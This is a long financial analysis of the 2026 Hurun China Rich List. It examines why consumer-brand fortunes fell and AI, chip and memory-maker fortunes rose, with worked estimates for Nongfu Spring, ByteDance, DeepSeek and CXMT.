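Phoenix's figure for Wantai leaves out the last four months of 2025, when the company's shares may also have fallen. But Zhong lost only 15 billion yuan between September 2025 and 15 January 2026, when Hurun valued his fortune at 515 billion, according to Finet (2026). He lost the other 105 billion between January and September 2026, and the fall in Wantai's shares explains only about a seventh of that.

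Phoenix's figure for Nongfu is too low, mostly because it leaves out the exchange rate. It counts only the fall in market value from a 2025 peak of more than 550 billion Hong Kong dollars to 445 billion. The Hong Kong dollar also fell against the yuan over the year, which cost Zhong about another 20 billion yuan. With both effects included, Phoenix's market values give a loss of about 100 billion yuan on Nongfu.

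Hurun may have singled out Wantai because its shares fell by a larger percentage, or because Nongfu's business was doing well. But the size of each stake matters more to Zhong's fortune than the percentage change in its shares. By late October, Nongfu's market value had recovered 3% from the snapshot date while Wantai's had fallen another 14%, and together these changes would have made Zhong about 6 billion yuan richer.

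### Falls in price and falls in business

Nongfu Spring earned 8.89 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 16.6% more than a year earlier, on revenue of 29.7 billion. Tea has overtaken packaged water as its biggest product. Tea brought in 13.1 billion, up 30.1%, and water 9.6 billion, up 2.1%.

Assuming full-year profit is twice the half-year figure, Nongfu's price-to-earnings ratio fell 37%, from about 34 in 2025 to 21.5 in 2026, while its profit grew.

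The next table does the same for Eastroc and Pop Mart. It uses the owners' fortunes instead of market values and, for Pop Mart, revenue instead of profit, so the results are approximate.

| Company | Change in business | Change in value | Change in value per yuan of business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nongfu Spring | +16.6% (first-half profit) | −27% | −37% |
| Eastroc | +20.7% (first-half profit) | −47% | −56% |
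| Pop Mart | −45% to −50% (third-quarter revenue) | −52% | −4% to −13% |

The fall at Nongfu and Eastroc came entirely from lower valuations. At Pop Mart, nearly all of it came from weaker business, because Labubu dolls are a passing fashion. Pop Mart had reported revenue growth of 245% to 250% for the third quarter of 2025, so the drop is measured against the height of the craze. Even after the drop, revenue was 1.7 to 1.9 times its level two years earlier.

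Pop Mart reported a fall in third-quarter revenue on 27 October, the day Hurun released the list and eight weeks after the snapshot date. The family's fortune had already halved before the announcement. Investors, who can watch resale prices and shop queues, had apparently expected the fall in revenue. In September, the drop in the share price might have looked like only a change in investor sentiment, because the last published accounts did not yet show the fall in revenue.

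That weakens Phoenix's case that fortunes such as Zhong's fell only because the market was digesting last year's excessive expectations. Healthy accounts for the first half of 2026 can't rule out worse ones later. Nor would investors have to expect anything dramatic at Nongfu. Suppose they want a return of 8% a year and the company pays out all its profit. The share price then follows this formula:

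*price ÷ yearly profit = 1 ÷ (required return − expected yearly growth)*

A price of 34 times earnings implies that profit will grow about 5% a year forever, and 21.5 times implies about 3.3%. Cutting expected growth by less than two percentage points would therefore remove 37% of Nongfu's value. Tea provided about three quarters of the company's extra revenue in the first half, and investors could reasonably doubt that tea sales will keep growing 30% a year.

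The two people Luan interviewed differ on how much the falls matter. Shen Meng of the investment firm Chanson Capital sees little connection between these fortunes and the underlying businesses. He thinks share prices follow market sentiment, while most of the consumer companies on the list sell necessities and will have steady sales as long as China's population stays this large. Zhu Danpeng, of a food safety association in Guangdong, agrees that the companies' core markets are stable but thinks growth has become harder because of the economy and a lack of new ideas. Both could be right about Nongfu, since a steady business that stops growing deserves a lower multiple. Shen's argument about necessities doesn't apply to Pop Mart, because its Labubu toys aren't necessities.

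### Correction or decline

Hoogewerf argued that the falls in four of these fortunes, those of Lei, Zhong, Pony Ma and Wang, are only a rational pullback, according to 凤凰网's *张一鸣以6700亿元登顶中国首富，刷新中国首富财富纪录* (2026). The table covers the five largest losses, in billions of yuan, to test Hurun's claim that such fortunes are still higher than two years ago. The 2024 figures come from that year's list or are worked back from the 2025 gains.

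| Owner | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change over two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang Ning's family | about 30 | 182 | 87.5 | nearly tripled |
| Lei Jun | 130 | 326 | 169 | +30% |
| Zhong Shanshan | 340 | 530 | 410 | +21% |
| Pony Ma | 315 | 465 | 346 | +10% |
| Colin Huang | 245 | 314 | 202 | −18% |

Hoogewerf is right about the four he was asked about. Huang is an exception because he lost more in 2026 than he gained in 2025.

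Almost any fortune also looks good over these two years because the starting point was low. The 2024 list had shrunk for the third year in a row after what Hoogewerf called a difficult year for the economy and stock markets, ABC News reports. The Hang Seng index rose 41% over the same two years, or about 33% in yuan. Zhong's and Pony Ma's fortunes lagged well behind the index, Lei's roughly matched it, and only Wang's did much better.

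Zhong's wealth in 2026 is about 5% higher than in 2021 and 10% lower than in 2022. Fortune reported 60.5 billion dollars for 2021, which was about 390 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time. Growth of 17% from there gives the 455 billion yuan that 东方财富网 reports for 2022, so the same site's figure of 500 billion for 2021 is wrong. Zhong's wealth has mostly risen and fallen with Nongfu's share price, while the company has grown.

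Judging by the accounts published so far, "correction" fairly describes what happened to Zhong, Pony Ma and the Lins. For Pop Mart and Muyuan, it leaves out a real fall in sales or selling prices. The word also implies that share prices in 2025 were too high. If they were, part of the 42% rise in the list's total wealth that year came from investors overvaluing companies, and they could be making a similar mistake with the AI and chip companies behind the fortunes of 2026.

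### Consumer founders who held on

Some consumer fortunes grew. Yan Bin, whose Reignwood group sells Red Bull in China, was the only leading food and drink owner Luan reviewed whose fortune grew, rising slightly to 66.5 billion yuan. The fortune of Pang Kang of the soy sauce maker Haitian fell 12%, and that of Kelly Zong of the drinks company Wahaha slipped to 83.5 billion. The family of He Xiangjian, who founded the appliance maker Midea, gained 32 billion, but 证券时报 attributes part of Midea's growth to sales to other businesses.

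Hoogewerf points instead to four newer names: Zhang Junjie of the tea chain Chagee, Nie Yunchen of the tea chain Heytea, Lu Jianxia of Manner Coffee and Xu Gaoming of the jeweller Laopu Gold. He says that all four became dollar billionaires within the past two years by selling small luxuries and services. Zhang, Nie and Lu are three of the six self-made people on the list aged 35 or under, and Zhang, at 31, is the youngest self-made person on it.

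These fortunes did not necessarily grow in 2026. Hoogewerf's two-year period includes the 2025 rally, when Xu already had 69.5 billion yuan, and Hoogewerf does not say how any of the four fortunes has changed since then. The four fortunes are good evidence that people could still get rich from Chinese consumers after 2024, but weak evidence that people were still doing so in 2026, when Zhong lost 120 billion yuan.

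## AI company fortunes from 2023 to 2026

AI produced the largest gain on the 2026 list, 200 billion yuan for Zhang Yiming, and the richest newcomer, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. 证券时报 reports that up to 2019, nobody on Hurun's lists had AI as a main business.

Most of the new AI companies build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The American company OpenAI made these models famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot were founded in 2023, and ByteDance released its chat assistant, Doubao, the same year.

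Their founders' fortunes were still modest in early 2025. Hurun's global list that year put Yang Zhilin of Moonshot at 7.3 billion yuan, according to Shine's *Latest wealth ranking reflects the power of AI*, and Liang at 33 billion, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder three times richer than OpenAI's Altman*. Hurun left Liang off its China list that October because he had said he would not commercialise DeepSeek. The China list therefore has no 2025 figure to compare with his 280 billion yuan in 2026, and the earlier estimate appears only on the global list.

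### From two newcomers to 160 entries

In March 2026, Hurun's global list had 318 new Chinese billionaires, and Hurun linked only two of them directly to AI. According to a China Speakers Bureau summary, Hoogewerf then saw AI as a sluggish source of wealth in China. Seven months later, he called AI "the biggest single wealth engine on this list" and counted 160 people who make their money from it, the Associated Press reports.

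The two counts measure different things.

| | March 2026 global list | October 2026 China list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot date | 15 January | 1 September |
| Minimum fortune | 1 billion dollars | 5 billion yuan, or about 740 million dollars |
| People counted | New Chinese billionaires linked directly to AI | All entries involved in AI, with AI as their leading direction |
| Result | 2 | about 160 |

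The March figure counts only new billionaires, while the October figure also includes existing ones, such as Zhang, and people whose fortunes are too small for the global list.

Hurun also seems to have widened its definition of an AI fortune. In March it counted 114 AI billionaires worldwide, including Americans such as Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, The Standard reports. That count was for January. About 77% of the entries on the October list are dollar billionaires. If the same is true of the AI entries, China alone had about 123 AI billionaires in September, more than the worldwide count for January. Yet the total number of Chinese dollar billionaires grew by only 66 from January to September.

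Chip makers may explain much of the difference. The newsletter asiabits lists 18 new semiconductor billionaires in March separately from the AI ones, while Hoogewerf's AI newcomers in October include the founder of the chip designer MetaX. Hurun could therefore have classified the same person under chips in January and under AI in September, even if the business had not changed.

New company valuations also explain some of the increase. Hoogewerf and 证券时报 name eight newcomers with AI fortunes: four from DeepSeek, which took outside investors for the first time in 2026, two from Zhipu, and one each from MiniMax and MetaX, which had recently listed. One of the eight, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, had already appeared as a newcomer on the March list. There were certainly others, but even if a third of October's 263 newcomers had AI fortunes, which is a generous guess, about 70 of the 160 would already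 have been on the previous China list.

The wider definition and the inclusion of established fortunes probably account for most of the difference between two and 160. Listings and funding rounds account for much more of the money, because just one of them produced the 280 billion yuan attributed to Liang.

Not everyone in AI has become richer. Robin Li founded the search engine company Baidu, which released one of the first Chinese rivals to ChatGPT. He had 12 billion dollars (about 83 billion yuan) in January 2026, but Phoenix reports that he has since dropped out of the top 100. He must therefore have less than the founder of the robot maker Unitree, who is 78th with 69.5 billion yuan.

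### ByteDance and Zhang Yiming

Almost all of Zhang's wealth is his 20.3% stake in ByteDance. If he held the same stake in 2025, dividing his fortune that year by 20.3% gives the company's approximate valuation.

| | 2025 list | 2026 list | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang's fortune | 470 billion yuan | 670 billion yuan | +43% |
| ByteDance at a 20.3% stake | 2.3 trillion yuan | 3.3 trillion yuan | +43% |
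| The same in dollars | 325 billion | 493 billion | +52% |

Zhang's fortune grew steadily over the year. Hurun put it at 79 billion dollars, or about 545 billion yuan, on 15 January 2026, so it grew by roughly 75 billion yuan in the first four and a half months and 125 billion in the next seven and a half. Forbes put it at 69.3 billion dollars that January, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts*. That is 12% less than Hurun's figure, even though the fortune consists almost entirely of one stake.

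Hoogewerf said in English that Zhang had made "almost all" of his fortune "on the back of AI". In a milder Chinese statement in 新浪财经, he said that almost all of the fortune came from ByteDance, credited the video apps Douyin and TikTok as well as Doubao, and added that progress in AI had made the market reassess the company.

ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and shopping on its video apps. Wu Xiaobo Channel, citing the American technology site The Information, puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at about 120 billion dollars, 30% more than a year earlier. If investors had valued each dollar of revenue the same as before, Zhang's fortune would also have risen 30%, from 65.9 billion dollars to about 86 billion. Revenue growth would then account for 20 billion of his 34 billion dollar gain, and a change in investors' expectations for the other 14 billion.

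ByteDance's profit, however, fell from a year earlier to 20 billion dollars in the first half of 2026. Doubling that to estimate annual profit puts the company's valuation at about 12 times earnings. On the same basis, the multiple was at most 8 in 2025, when profit was higher and the valuation lower. Had the multiple not changed, Zhang's fortune would have fallen. By this measure, his entire gain comes from investors expecting more of ByteDance in the future.

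AI is the obvious reason for them to do so, and it also helps explain the lower profit, since ByteDance is spending heavily on models and computing power. The company arranged a $29.6 billion loan in September. Its AI app, Doubao, had 419 million monthly users that month, 144% more than a year earlier and 138 million more than the next two Chinese AI apps combined.

Doubao's users do not necessarily bring in profit, and answering their questions uses computing power, which costs money. ByteDance's valuation rose by nearly 1 trillion yuan. At 12 times earnings, justifying that increase would take about 80 billion yuan of additional profit a year, or 190 yuan from each of Doubao's monthly users. ByteDance could earn part of it by selling AI services to companies. The increase is conceivable for a group that already earns about 270 billion yuan a year, but ByteDance has not yet achieved it.

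ByteDance's older businesses also gave investors reasons to pay more. In July, people in China spent more time on its Douyin app than on Tencent's WeChat for the first time. Its short-drama app, Hongguo, doubled its daily users to 168 million, more than China's four leading long-video sites combined. Sales outside China have grown to about 30% of revenue.

TikTok had faced the threat of a US ban for years. ByteDance has now set up a joint venture, in which it keeps 19.9%, to handle the app's US data. Hoogewerf values the venture at about $14 billion, so ByteDance's stake is worth less than $3 billion, well under 1% of the company's value. The settlement matters more because it makes a ban less likely, which would have led investors to value the rest of TikTok more highly even without any progress in AI.

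Hoogewerf's claim is nearly true if AI includes the machine learning that Douyin and TikTok have always used to choose which video a user sees next. Better models keep people watching and make advertisements more effective. But both apps already relied on machine learning in 2019, when Zhang was already on the list and Hurun counted nobody with AI as a main business. If AI means the language models and assistants that have appeared since 2023, it probably explains a large part of the 200 billion yuan, but the growth in revenue makes "almost all" hard to accept.

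### DeepSeek and Liang Wenfeng

Liang made his first fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, and started DeepSeek out of it in 2023. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could download and use. The company first took money from outside investors in June 2026.

He was still reluctant to run DeepSeek for profit at that point. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder repeatedly told investors in May that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. In October, Hoogewerf described DeepSeek as not yet fully commercialised. The main change since 2025 was that investors had put a valuation on the company.

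Hurun used a DeepSeek valuation of just over 50 billion dollars. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) puts the company's value after the June round at about 330 billion yuan (49 billion dollars). Liang's 280 billion yuan is 85% of that. *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (China Money Network, 2026) gives a higher range for the same round, 52 to 59 billion dollars, which would imply a stake of 71% to 80%.

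Liang's fortune is hard to estimate from official ownership records. An August filing, made because DeepSeek was buying shares in Unitree, shows that he owns 31.0% of DeepSeek directly and controls another 68.7% through two partnerships (金融界, *宇树科技IPO定价出炉*, 2026). The combined 99.7% measures his control of the company, not his share of its value, because the general partner of a limited partnership makes the decisions while other people can own nearly all the assets. Liang's management company, for example, holds 0.0001% of the partnership for DeepSeek's latest investors but still runs it.

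An estimate that Liang owns 85% of DeepSeek fits the other known shares. Outside investors supplied about 31 billion yuan of the June round, which would buy them 9% of a company worth 330 billion. Three of Liang's colleagues are also on the 2026 list, so each has at least 5 billion yuan. If all their money is in DeepSeek, together they own at least another 4.5%. These shares add up to about 99%. The fit could be partly luck, because some of Liang's 280 billion yuan may come from High-Flyer, which would make his stake in DeepSeek smaller.

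DeepSeek started a second funding round in July, at first sought 50 billion yuan, and raised 105.5 billion. The table compares the rounds, in billions of yuan. Subtracting the new money from the value after a round gives the price investors put on the existing company.

| | June 2026 | Second round, reported in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New money | 51 | 105.5 |
| Of which from Liang | about 20 | none reported |
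| Value before the new money | about 279 | 510 |
| Value after the new money | about 330 | 615.5 |
| State investors' share of the new money | 2% | 27% |

The valuation nearly doubled from 330 billion to 615.5 billion, but existing owners gained less than that because 105.5 billion of the new valuation is cash that other people paid in. The existing shares rose 55%, from 330 billion in June to 510 billion in the second round. The same increase would raise Liang's fortune from 280 billion to about 430 billion. If every other fortune stayed the same, he would move from seventh to second on Hurun's list, ahead of Zhong Shanshan.

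Registration records support the reported size of the round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, close to the 17.1% obtained by dividing 105.5 billion by 615.5 billion. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount.

Hurun could have used a price close to the higher one. 金融界 reported on 6 August, almost four weeks before the snapshot date, that DeepSeek was seeking money at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the investment. Investors had not yet signed, so the June price was the more cautious choice. Liang's estimated fortune also depends heavily on who owns the partnerships. 金融界 multiplied the 500 billion by his direct stake alone and got 155 billion yuan, little more than a third of the 430 billion that Hurun's implied stake would give at nearly the same price.

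### What DeepSeek's investors were buying

A funding round sets a price differently from a stock market. Liang supplied about 39% of the money in the June round himself, so the largest buyer was also the main owner. Zhidx's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information, reports that nearly all the other investors had to put their money into an entity under Liang's control, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that second-round investors have no votes either.

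They also saw little of DeepSeek's internal information. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that DeepSeek vetted the investors, turned down at least one that several funds had wanted to bring in, and told those who asked for better terms that there was almost no room to negotiate.

Restrictions like these normally make a share worth less to a buyer, so the fact that so many investors accepted them suggests they would have paid even more for ordinary shares. But some of them were not investing for dividends or a resale. 杨 reports that most of the industrial investors cared mainly about working with DeepSeek, and that some of the internet companies in the round plan to do business with it. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan each time, in total about 0.6% of its own market value. It could lose all of that and still consider the investment worthwhile if closer ties to DeepSeek helped it keep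 up with ByteDance. A price that includes such benefits overstates what DeepSeek's profits alone are worth, and Hurun's method applies that price to Liang's whole stake.

The battery maker CATL, whose founder is third on the list, was the other large investor in DeepSeek. Thirteen listed companies, including a mining group, the bubble tea chain Mixue and MetaX, backed a fund that invested 7.5 billion yuan. If DeepSeek's value falls, shareholders in quite different industries will bear some of the loss.

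### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

The other model companies have produced much smaller fortunes.

| Founder | Company | Fortune in 2026, billion yuan | Source of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot | 47 | Private valuation |
| Liu Debing | Zhipu | 39.5 | Hong Kong shares |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu | 27.5 | Hong Kong shares |
| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | 22.5 | Hong Kong shares |

The four have a combined 136.5 billion yuan, less than half of Liang's fortune and about a fifth of Zhang's. Hoogewerf says an AI wave is producing billionaires in batches. Excluding Zhang, however, Liang holds two thirds of the wealth among founders of AI model companies.

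Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and MiniMax, from Shanghai, is known for companion chatbots and video generators. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024, the last full year in their listing documents, Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan and lost nearly 3 billion yuan. MiniMax had revenue of about 30 million dollars and lost 465 million dollars, although part of that loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its own preferred shares. Because neither company has profits, the founders' fortunes depend on what investors think the businesses may eventually earn.

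Such valuations can be unstable. Zhidx reported at the end of October that both companies' share prices had dropped considerably, partly because early investors had become free to sell. Investors who buy before a listing usually have to hold their shares for a set period, often six months, after which many more shares can come onto the market at once.

Six months from January is July, so Hurun's September figures may already include much of the fall. That would also make the fall consistent with 证券时报's report that AI fortunes rose strongly between the snapshot date and late October. However, the report singles out Zhang, and a gain at ByteDance could easily outweigh a further loss at Zhipu or MiniMax.

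Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, has no share price. Wu Xiaobo Channel reports that Yang's fortune grew 544% in a year, which implies that he had 7.3 billion yuan on the 2025 China list. Hurun had given the same figure in January 2025, so it apparently left its estimate unchanged that year and then multiplied it by 6.4 the next. Moonshot's valuation rose just as much if Yang kept the same share of the company, and more if he gave up part of it to new investors. At 33, he is the richest self-made person aged 35 or under on the list.

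### Profits that have not arrived

For an investor in DeepSeek's second round to earn 15% a year over five years, a modest return for such a risky company, DeepSeek's value must double from 615.5 billion yuan to about 1.24 trillion. This assumes it pays no dividends and issues no more shares. If its shares then trade at 25 times earnings, it needs a yearly profit of about 50 billion yuan. By comparison, Nongfu Spring, which has sold drinks for three decades, is on course for a profit of about 18 billion yuan in 2026.

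DeepSeek has to get there with products known for their low prices. Hoogewerf calls tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, the steel of a new era, and cites industry estimates that China uses hundreds of trillions of them a day. The comparison supports the sceptics as much as the optimists, because a country can use enormous amounts of steel while its steelmakers compete on price and earn very little.

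During the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. US export controls and a shortage of memory chips pushed up the price. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partly because of this increase and partly, according to Zhidx, because it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble bursts.

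Those reserves are also part of the investors' case. DeepSeek raised 156.5 billion yuan in its two rounds, a quarter of its valuation. Any of this money it has not spent is cash, so that part of the valuation does not depend on future profits. The cash also lets DeepSeek keep buying chips through a slump in which weaker rivals might run out of money.

Investors may also be able to sell their stakes soon. DeepSeek has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. 刘 reports that DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027, which would end the five-year wait early. 杨 writes that investors who mainly want a financial return look at what they can expect to earn given the current valuation and the costs of investing. For them, a listing at a higher price would be enough, whether or not DeepSeek had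 earned its 50 billion yuan by then.

Whoever buys their shares would still need the profits. Zhang's fortune is safer in this respect because ByteDance's existing businesses already earn enough to support a valuation of 12 times earnings, while Zhipu and MiniMax have no comparable business. If investors stopped expecting any return from AI and went back to paying 8 times earnings for ByteDance, Zhang would lose about a third of his fortune and have some 440 billion yuan, still more than Zhong.

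## Chip and data-centre hardware fortunes in 2025 and 2026

The AI model companies have earned little so far, but they and their American competitors have spent heavily on data centres, the buildings full of servers where AI models are trained and run. Several owners of companies that supply parts for data centres gained more in 2026 than any founder of a model company except Zhang and Liang.

The table follows supply-chain order, from processors to data-centre buildings, with amounts in billions of yuan. Import replacement means Chinese customers switching from foreign chips to domestic ones.

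| Part | Owner and company | Change in fortune | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI processors | Chen Tianshi, Cambricon | +25, to 205 | Import replacement |
| AI processors | Chen Weiliang, MetaX | New at 37.5 | Import replacement |
| Memory chips | Zhu Yiming, CXMT and GigaDevice | +97, to 109 | AI demand worldwide and import replacement |
| Memory modules | Li Hu and Tian Hua, Techwinsemi | Nearly threefold growth | AI demand worldwide |
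| Optical modules | Wang Weixiu and his son, Innolight | +82 | AI demand worldwide |
| Circuit boards | Yuan Fugen's family, Dongshan Precision | +73 | Probably AI demand worldwide |
| Server rails | Lin Tsung-chi's family, King Slide | +104, to about 135 | AI demand worldwide |
| Data centres | Zhou Chaonan, Range Intelligent | +19, to 62 | AI demand in China |

### From the processor to the building

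Nvidia designs the most advanced AI processors. US export controls have kept it from selling its best chips in China, so ByteDance and Tencent turned to Chinese designs in 2025, according to 证券时报. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon made its first annual profit that year, 2.1 billion yuan.

Most of Chen Tianshi's rise came before the latest list. Shine reports that Hurun put his fortune at 87 billion yuan in January 2025, after it had more than quadrupled in a year. It must have reached 180 billion by that year's China list, so he gained about 93 billion in less than eight months and only 25 billion in the following twelve. He entered the top ten partly because the fortunes of Lei Jun and Colin Huang fell. If both had kept their 2025 fortunes, Chen would be twelfth.

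Chen Weiliang's stake in MetaX got a public price for the first time when the company listed in Shanghai in December 2025.

Processors need memory chips to hold the data they are working on. Zhu Yiming founded two Chinese memory companies, GigaDevice in 2005 and CXMT in 2016. His fortune rose 808%, the largest percentage gain in the table.

Training a large model takes thousands of processors in many servers, and the servers constantly exchange data. Optical modules turn a server's electrical signals into light, send them through glass fibre and turn them back at the other end. The industry is moving from modules that carry 800 gigabits a second to ones that carry twice as much. Phoenix reports that the leading makers have orders into next year and that their growth has risen from 30–50% a year to about 100%. Innolight sells most of its modules outside China.

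Wang Xin, whose company Dtech makes the fine drill bits that bore holes in the circuit boards connecting a server's chips, has 76.5 billion yuan. Phoenix calls her a new face in the women's ranking, but she can't be a newcomer to the main list, because the second-richest newcomer there has 69.5 billion.

The Yuan family's fortune rose by 73 billion yuan. Spending on AI data centres is a more likely explanation than robot parts, which Wu Xiaobo Channel credits for the gain. Robots are still a small market, and the family's company, Dongshan Precision, mainly makes circuit boards. In 2025 it agreed to buy the optical module company Source Photonics.

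Server rails are the steel slides that let a technician pull a server out of its rack. AI servers are heavier than ordinary ones and need stronger, more expensive rails. King Slide makes them in Taiwan, and its owners' fortune more than quadrupled.

Range Intelligent runs data centres, including their power supply and cooling, and rents out the space. In Hurun's release, published by 新浪财经, Hoogewerf attributes the 43% rise in Zhou's fortune to a shortage of data centres suitable for AI.

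### The memory shortage of 2026

CXMT makes DRAM, the fast memory that servers, computers and phones use while running. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long held more than 90% of the world market between them. 王 (2026) reports in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* that CXMT ranked fourth at the end of 2025, with 7.67% of sales.

Memory makers had cut production during a slump. Orders for AI servers jumped in 2025, and one AI server holds several times as much memory as an ordinary one, according to Phoenix. Supply couldn't keep up because a memory factory takes years to build and bring into full production. The large producers also shifted capacity to products for AI customers, which left less for other buyers.

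AI made CXMT rich mostly through this second effect, since comparatively few of its chips go into AI data centres. The company stated in its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), that AI accounted for a relatively small share of its revenue. A type of memory used mainly in phones brought in 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

The effect on CXMT's accounts was large. The table shows the profit belonging to CXMT's own shareholders, in billions of yuan. The second-quarter figures are the half-year results minus the first-quarter results.

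| Period | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 | 3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 | 49% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 99.5 | 52.8 | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 118.7 | 54.4 | 46% |

Higher prices turn into profit this quickly because a memory maker's costs are largely fixed. CXMT's buildings and machines made up more than half of its assets at the end of 2025. Depreciation on them cost it 24.7 billion yuan that year, or 40% of revenue, and would have been the same whatever the chips sold for. If CXMT had sold the same chips at twice the price, it would have taken in another 61.8 billion yuan at almost no extra cost. Before any additional tax, its profit would have risen from 1.9 billion yuan to about 64 billion. Part of that would have gone to outside investors, because CXMT owns less than a third of two of its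 main factory companies.

CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 7.1 times as high as a year earlier, 每日经济新闻's *多方资金加仓长鑫科技* (2026) reports. Even if the company had sold twice as much memory, its average price would have had to more than triple. In May it forecast a first-half profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan, but it made 77.6 billion.

Techwinsemi, known in Chinese as Demingli, buys all its memory chips and builds them into drives and modules, as its larger rival Longsys does. Suppose such a company pays 100 yuan for chips and normally sells the finished module for 115. If chip prices rise 50% while the chips are in its warehouse, it can charge about 165, and its profit grows from 15 yuan to 65. If prices fall 20% instead, it can charge only 95 and loses 5. Li and Tian's fortune therefore depends heavily on whether memory prices rise or fall.

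### CXMT's listing

CXMT sold new shares at 8.66 yuan each and began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market on 27 July 2026. It raised about 67 billion yuan, including money from extra shares issued in August. 金融界's *突破1000亿元！长鑫科技创始人朱一明身价暴涨* (2026) reports that the shares closed at 49 yuan on the first day. Investors traded shares worth 141 billion yuan that day.

A month later the company was worth 4 trillion yuan. That made it the most valuable listed company in China, ahead of Tencent and the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, which had once held that position. The table shows how the value of the company and of Zhu's 1.59 billion shares changed.

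| Date in 2026 | Share price, yuan | CXMT's value, trillion yuan | Zhu's shares, billion yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before trading | 8.66 | 0.58 | 13.8 |
| 27 July, close | 49.00 | 3.28 | 77.9 |
| 27 August, midday | 59.05 | 4.01 | 93.9 |
| 3 November, close | 38.80 | 2.63 | 61.7 |
| 4 December | 39.30 | 2.67 | 62.5 |

The August price comes from 财联社's *长鑫科技，市值再度站上4万亿元* (2026). On 27 October, the day Hurun published the list, CXMT was worth about 3 trillion yuan, according to 中国证券报's *长鑫科技，市值重返3万亿元* (2026). A week later, its shares closed at their lowest price since the listing amid a general fall in AI hardware stocks, according to 上海证券报's *长鑫科技收盘股价，创上市以来新低* (2026).

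CXMT responded with a plan to buy back up to 5 billion yuan of its own shares. That is less than 0.2% of its market value, too little to affect the price much except by showing confidence. In December, investors who had bought at 8.66 yuan still had four and a half times their money, while those who had bought on 27 August had lost a third.

The small supply of tradable shares probably exaggerated these movements. Existing owners had agreed not to sell for one to three years, and some buyers of new shares had also accepted restrictions. Only 6.7% of CXMT's shares could be traded at first, and two thirds of those were sold on the first day.

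Hurun took its snapshot five days after the date of the August price in the table. At that price, Zhu's CXMT shares were worth about 94 billion yuan, and his GigaDevice stake had been worth 15.6 billion in July. The two stakes total about 110 billion yuan, so Hurun seems to have counted all his CXMT shares and valued them close to their peak.

Counting all of Zhu's shares toward his fortune is debatable, because he has promised nearly half to CXMT's staff. The listing announcement sets out a plan to give employees 768 million shares, or the proceeds from selling them, over the ten years after a three-year lock-up. Zhu still holds these shares, which were worth 45 billion yuan at the August price. Without them, his fortune would have been about 64 billion yuan.

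The later fall in the share price matters almost as much. At the December price, Zhu's CXMT shares were worth 31 billion yuan less than on 27 August. If nothing else changed, that would reduce his fortune to about 78 billion yuan and move him from 39th place to between 59th and 78th.

### Who owns a company worth 4 trillion yuan

Zhu holds about 2.3% of CXMT, almost all of it through partnerships. Zhong Shanshan is nearly four times as rich as Zhu, with 84% of a company worth about a tenth as much as CXMT at its peak. In *打下万亿江山的存储大佬，终究成不了首富* (2026), Huxiu concludes that Zhu cannot become China's richest person with such a small stake, however valuable CXMT becomes.

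The stake is small because DRAM factories cost far more than a founder can pay. CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, and its accumulated losses were still 36.7 billion at the end of 2025. Other owners, many of them public, paid for the factories through those years and received most of the shares, though none of them controls the company alone.

Yicai's *长鑫科技批量造富* (2026) traces CXMT's ownership. An investment company controlled by the city of Hefei, where CXMT is based, owns 10.4% directly and roughly another 9.4% through its 48.9% share in the partnership that is CXMT's largest shareholder. At the peak, the city's combined stake was worth nearly 800 billion yuan, more than Zhang Yiming's fortune. Anhui province and a national chip fund together own another 15%, and Alibaba owns more than 4%.

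CXMT's staff scheme is another large owner. Excluding Zhu's part, its shares were worth about 207 billion yuan on 27 August, slightly more than Chen Tianshi's fortune. Thousands of employees share this stake, so hardly any of it appears on the list, which requires at least 5 billion yuan per entry. Among CXMT's directors and senior managers, only Zhu and the president, Cao Kanyu, held enough shares to qualify. DeepSeek has four entries, although it is worth less than a tenth of CXMT's peak value.

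CXMT's success therefore appears on a rich list as one fortune of 109 billion yuan, less than 3% of the company's value at the time. If Zhu had raised the money privately and kept a 30% stake, the same business would have made him the richest person in China by a wide margin.

### AI demand worldwide and import replacement

Both causes raise Chinese chip share prices, but different events would weaken them. If the United States lifted its export controls, companies whose chips replace foreign ones would face more competition. If technology companies worldwide cut AI spending, data-centre suppliers everywhere would lose orders.

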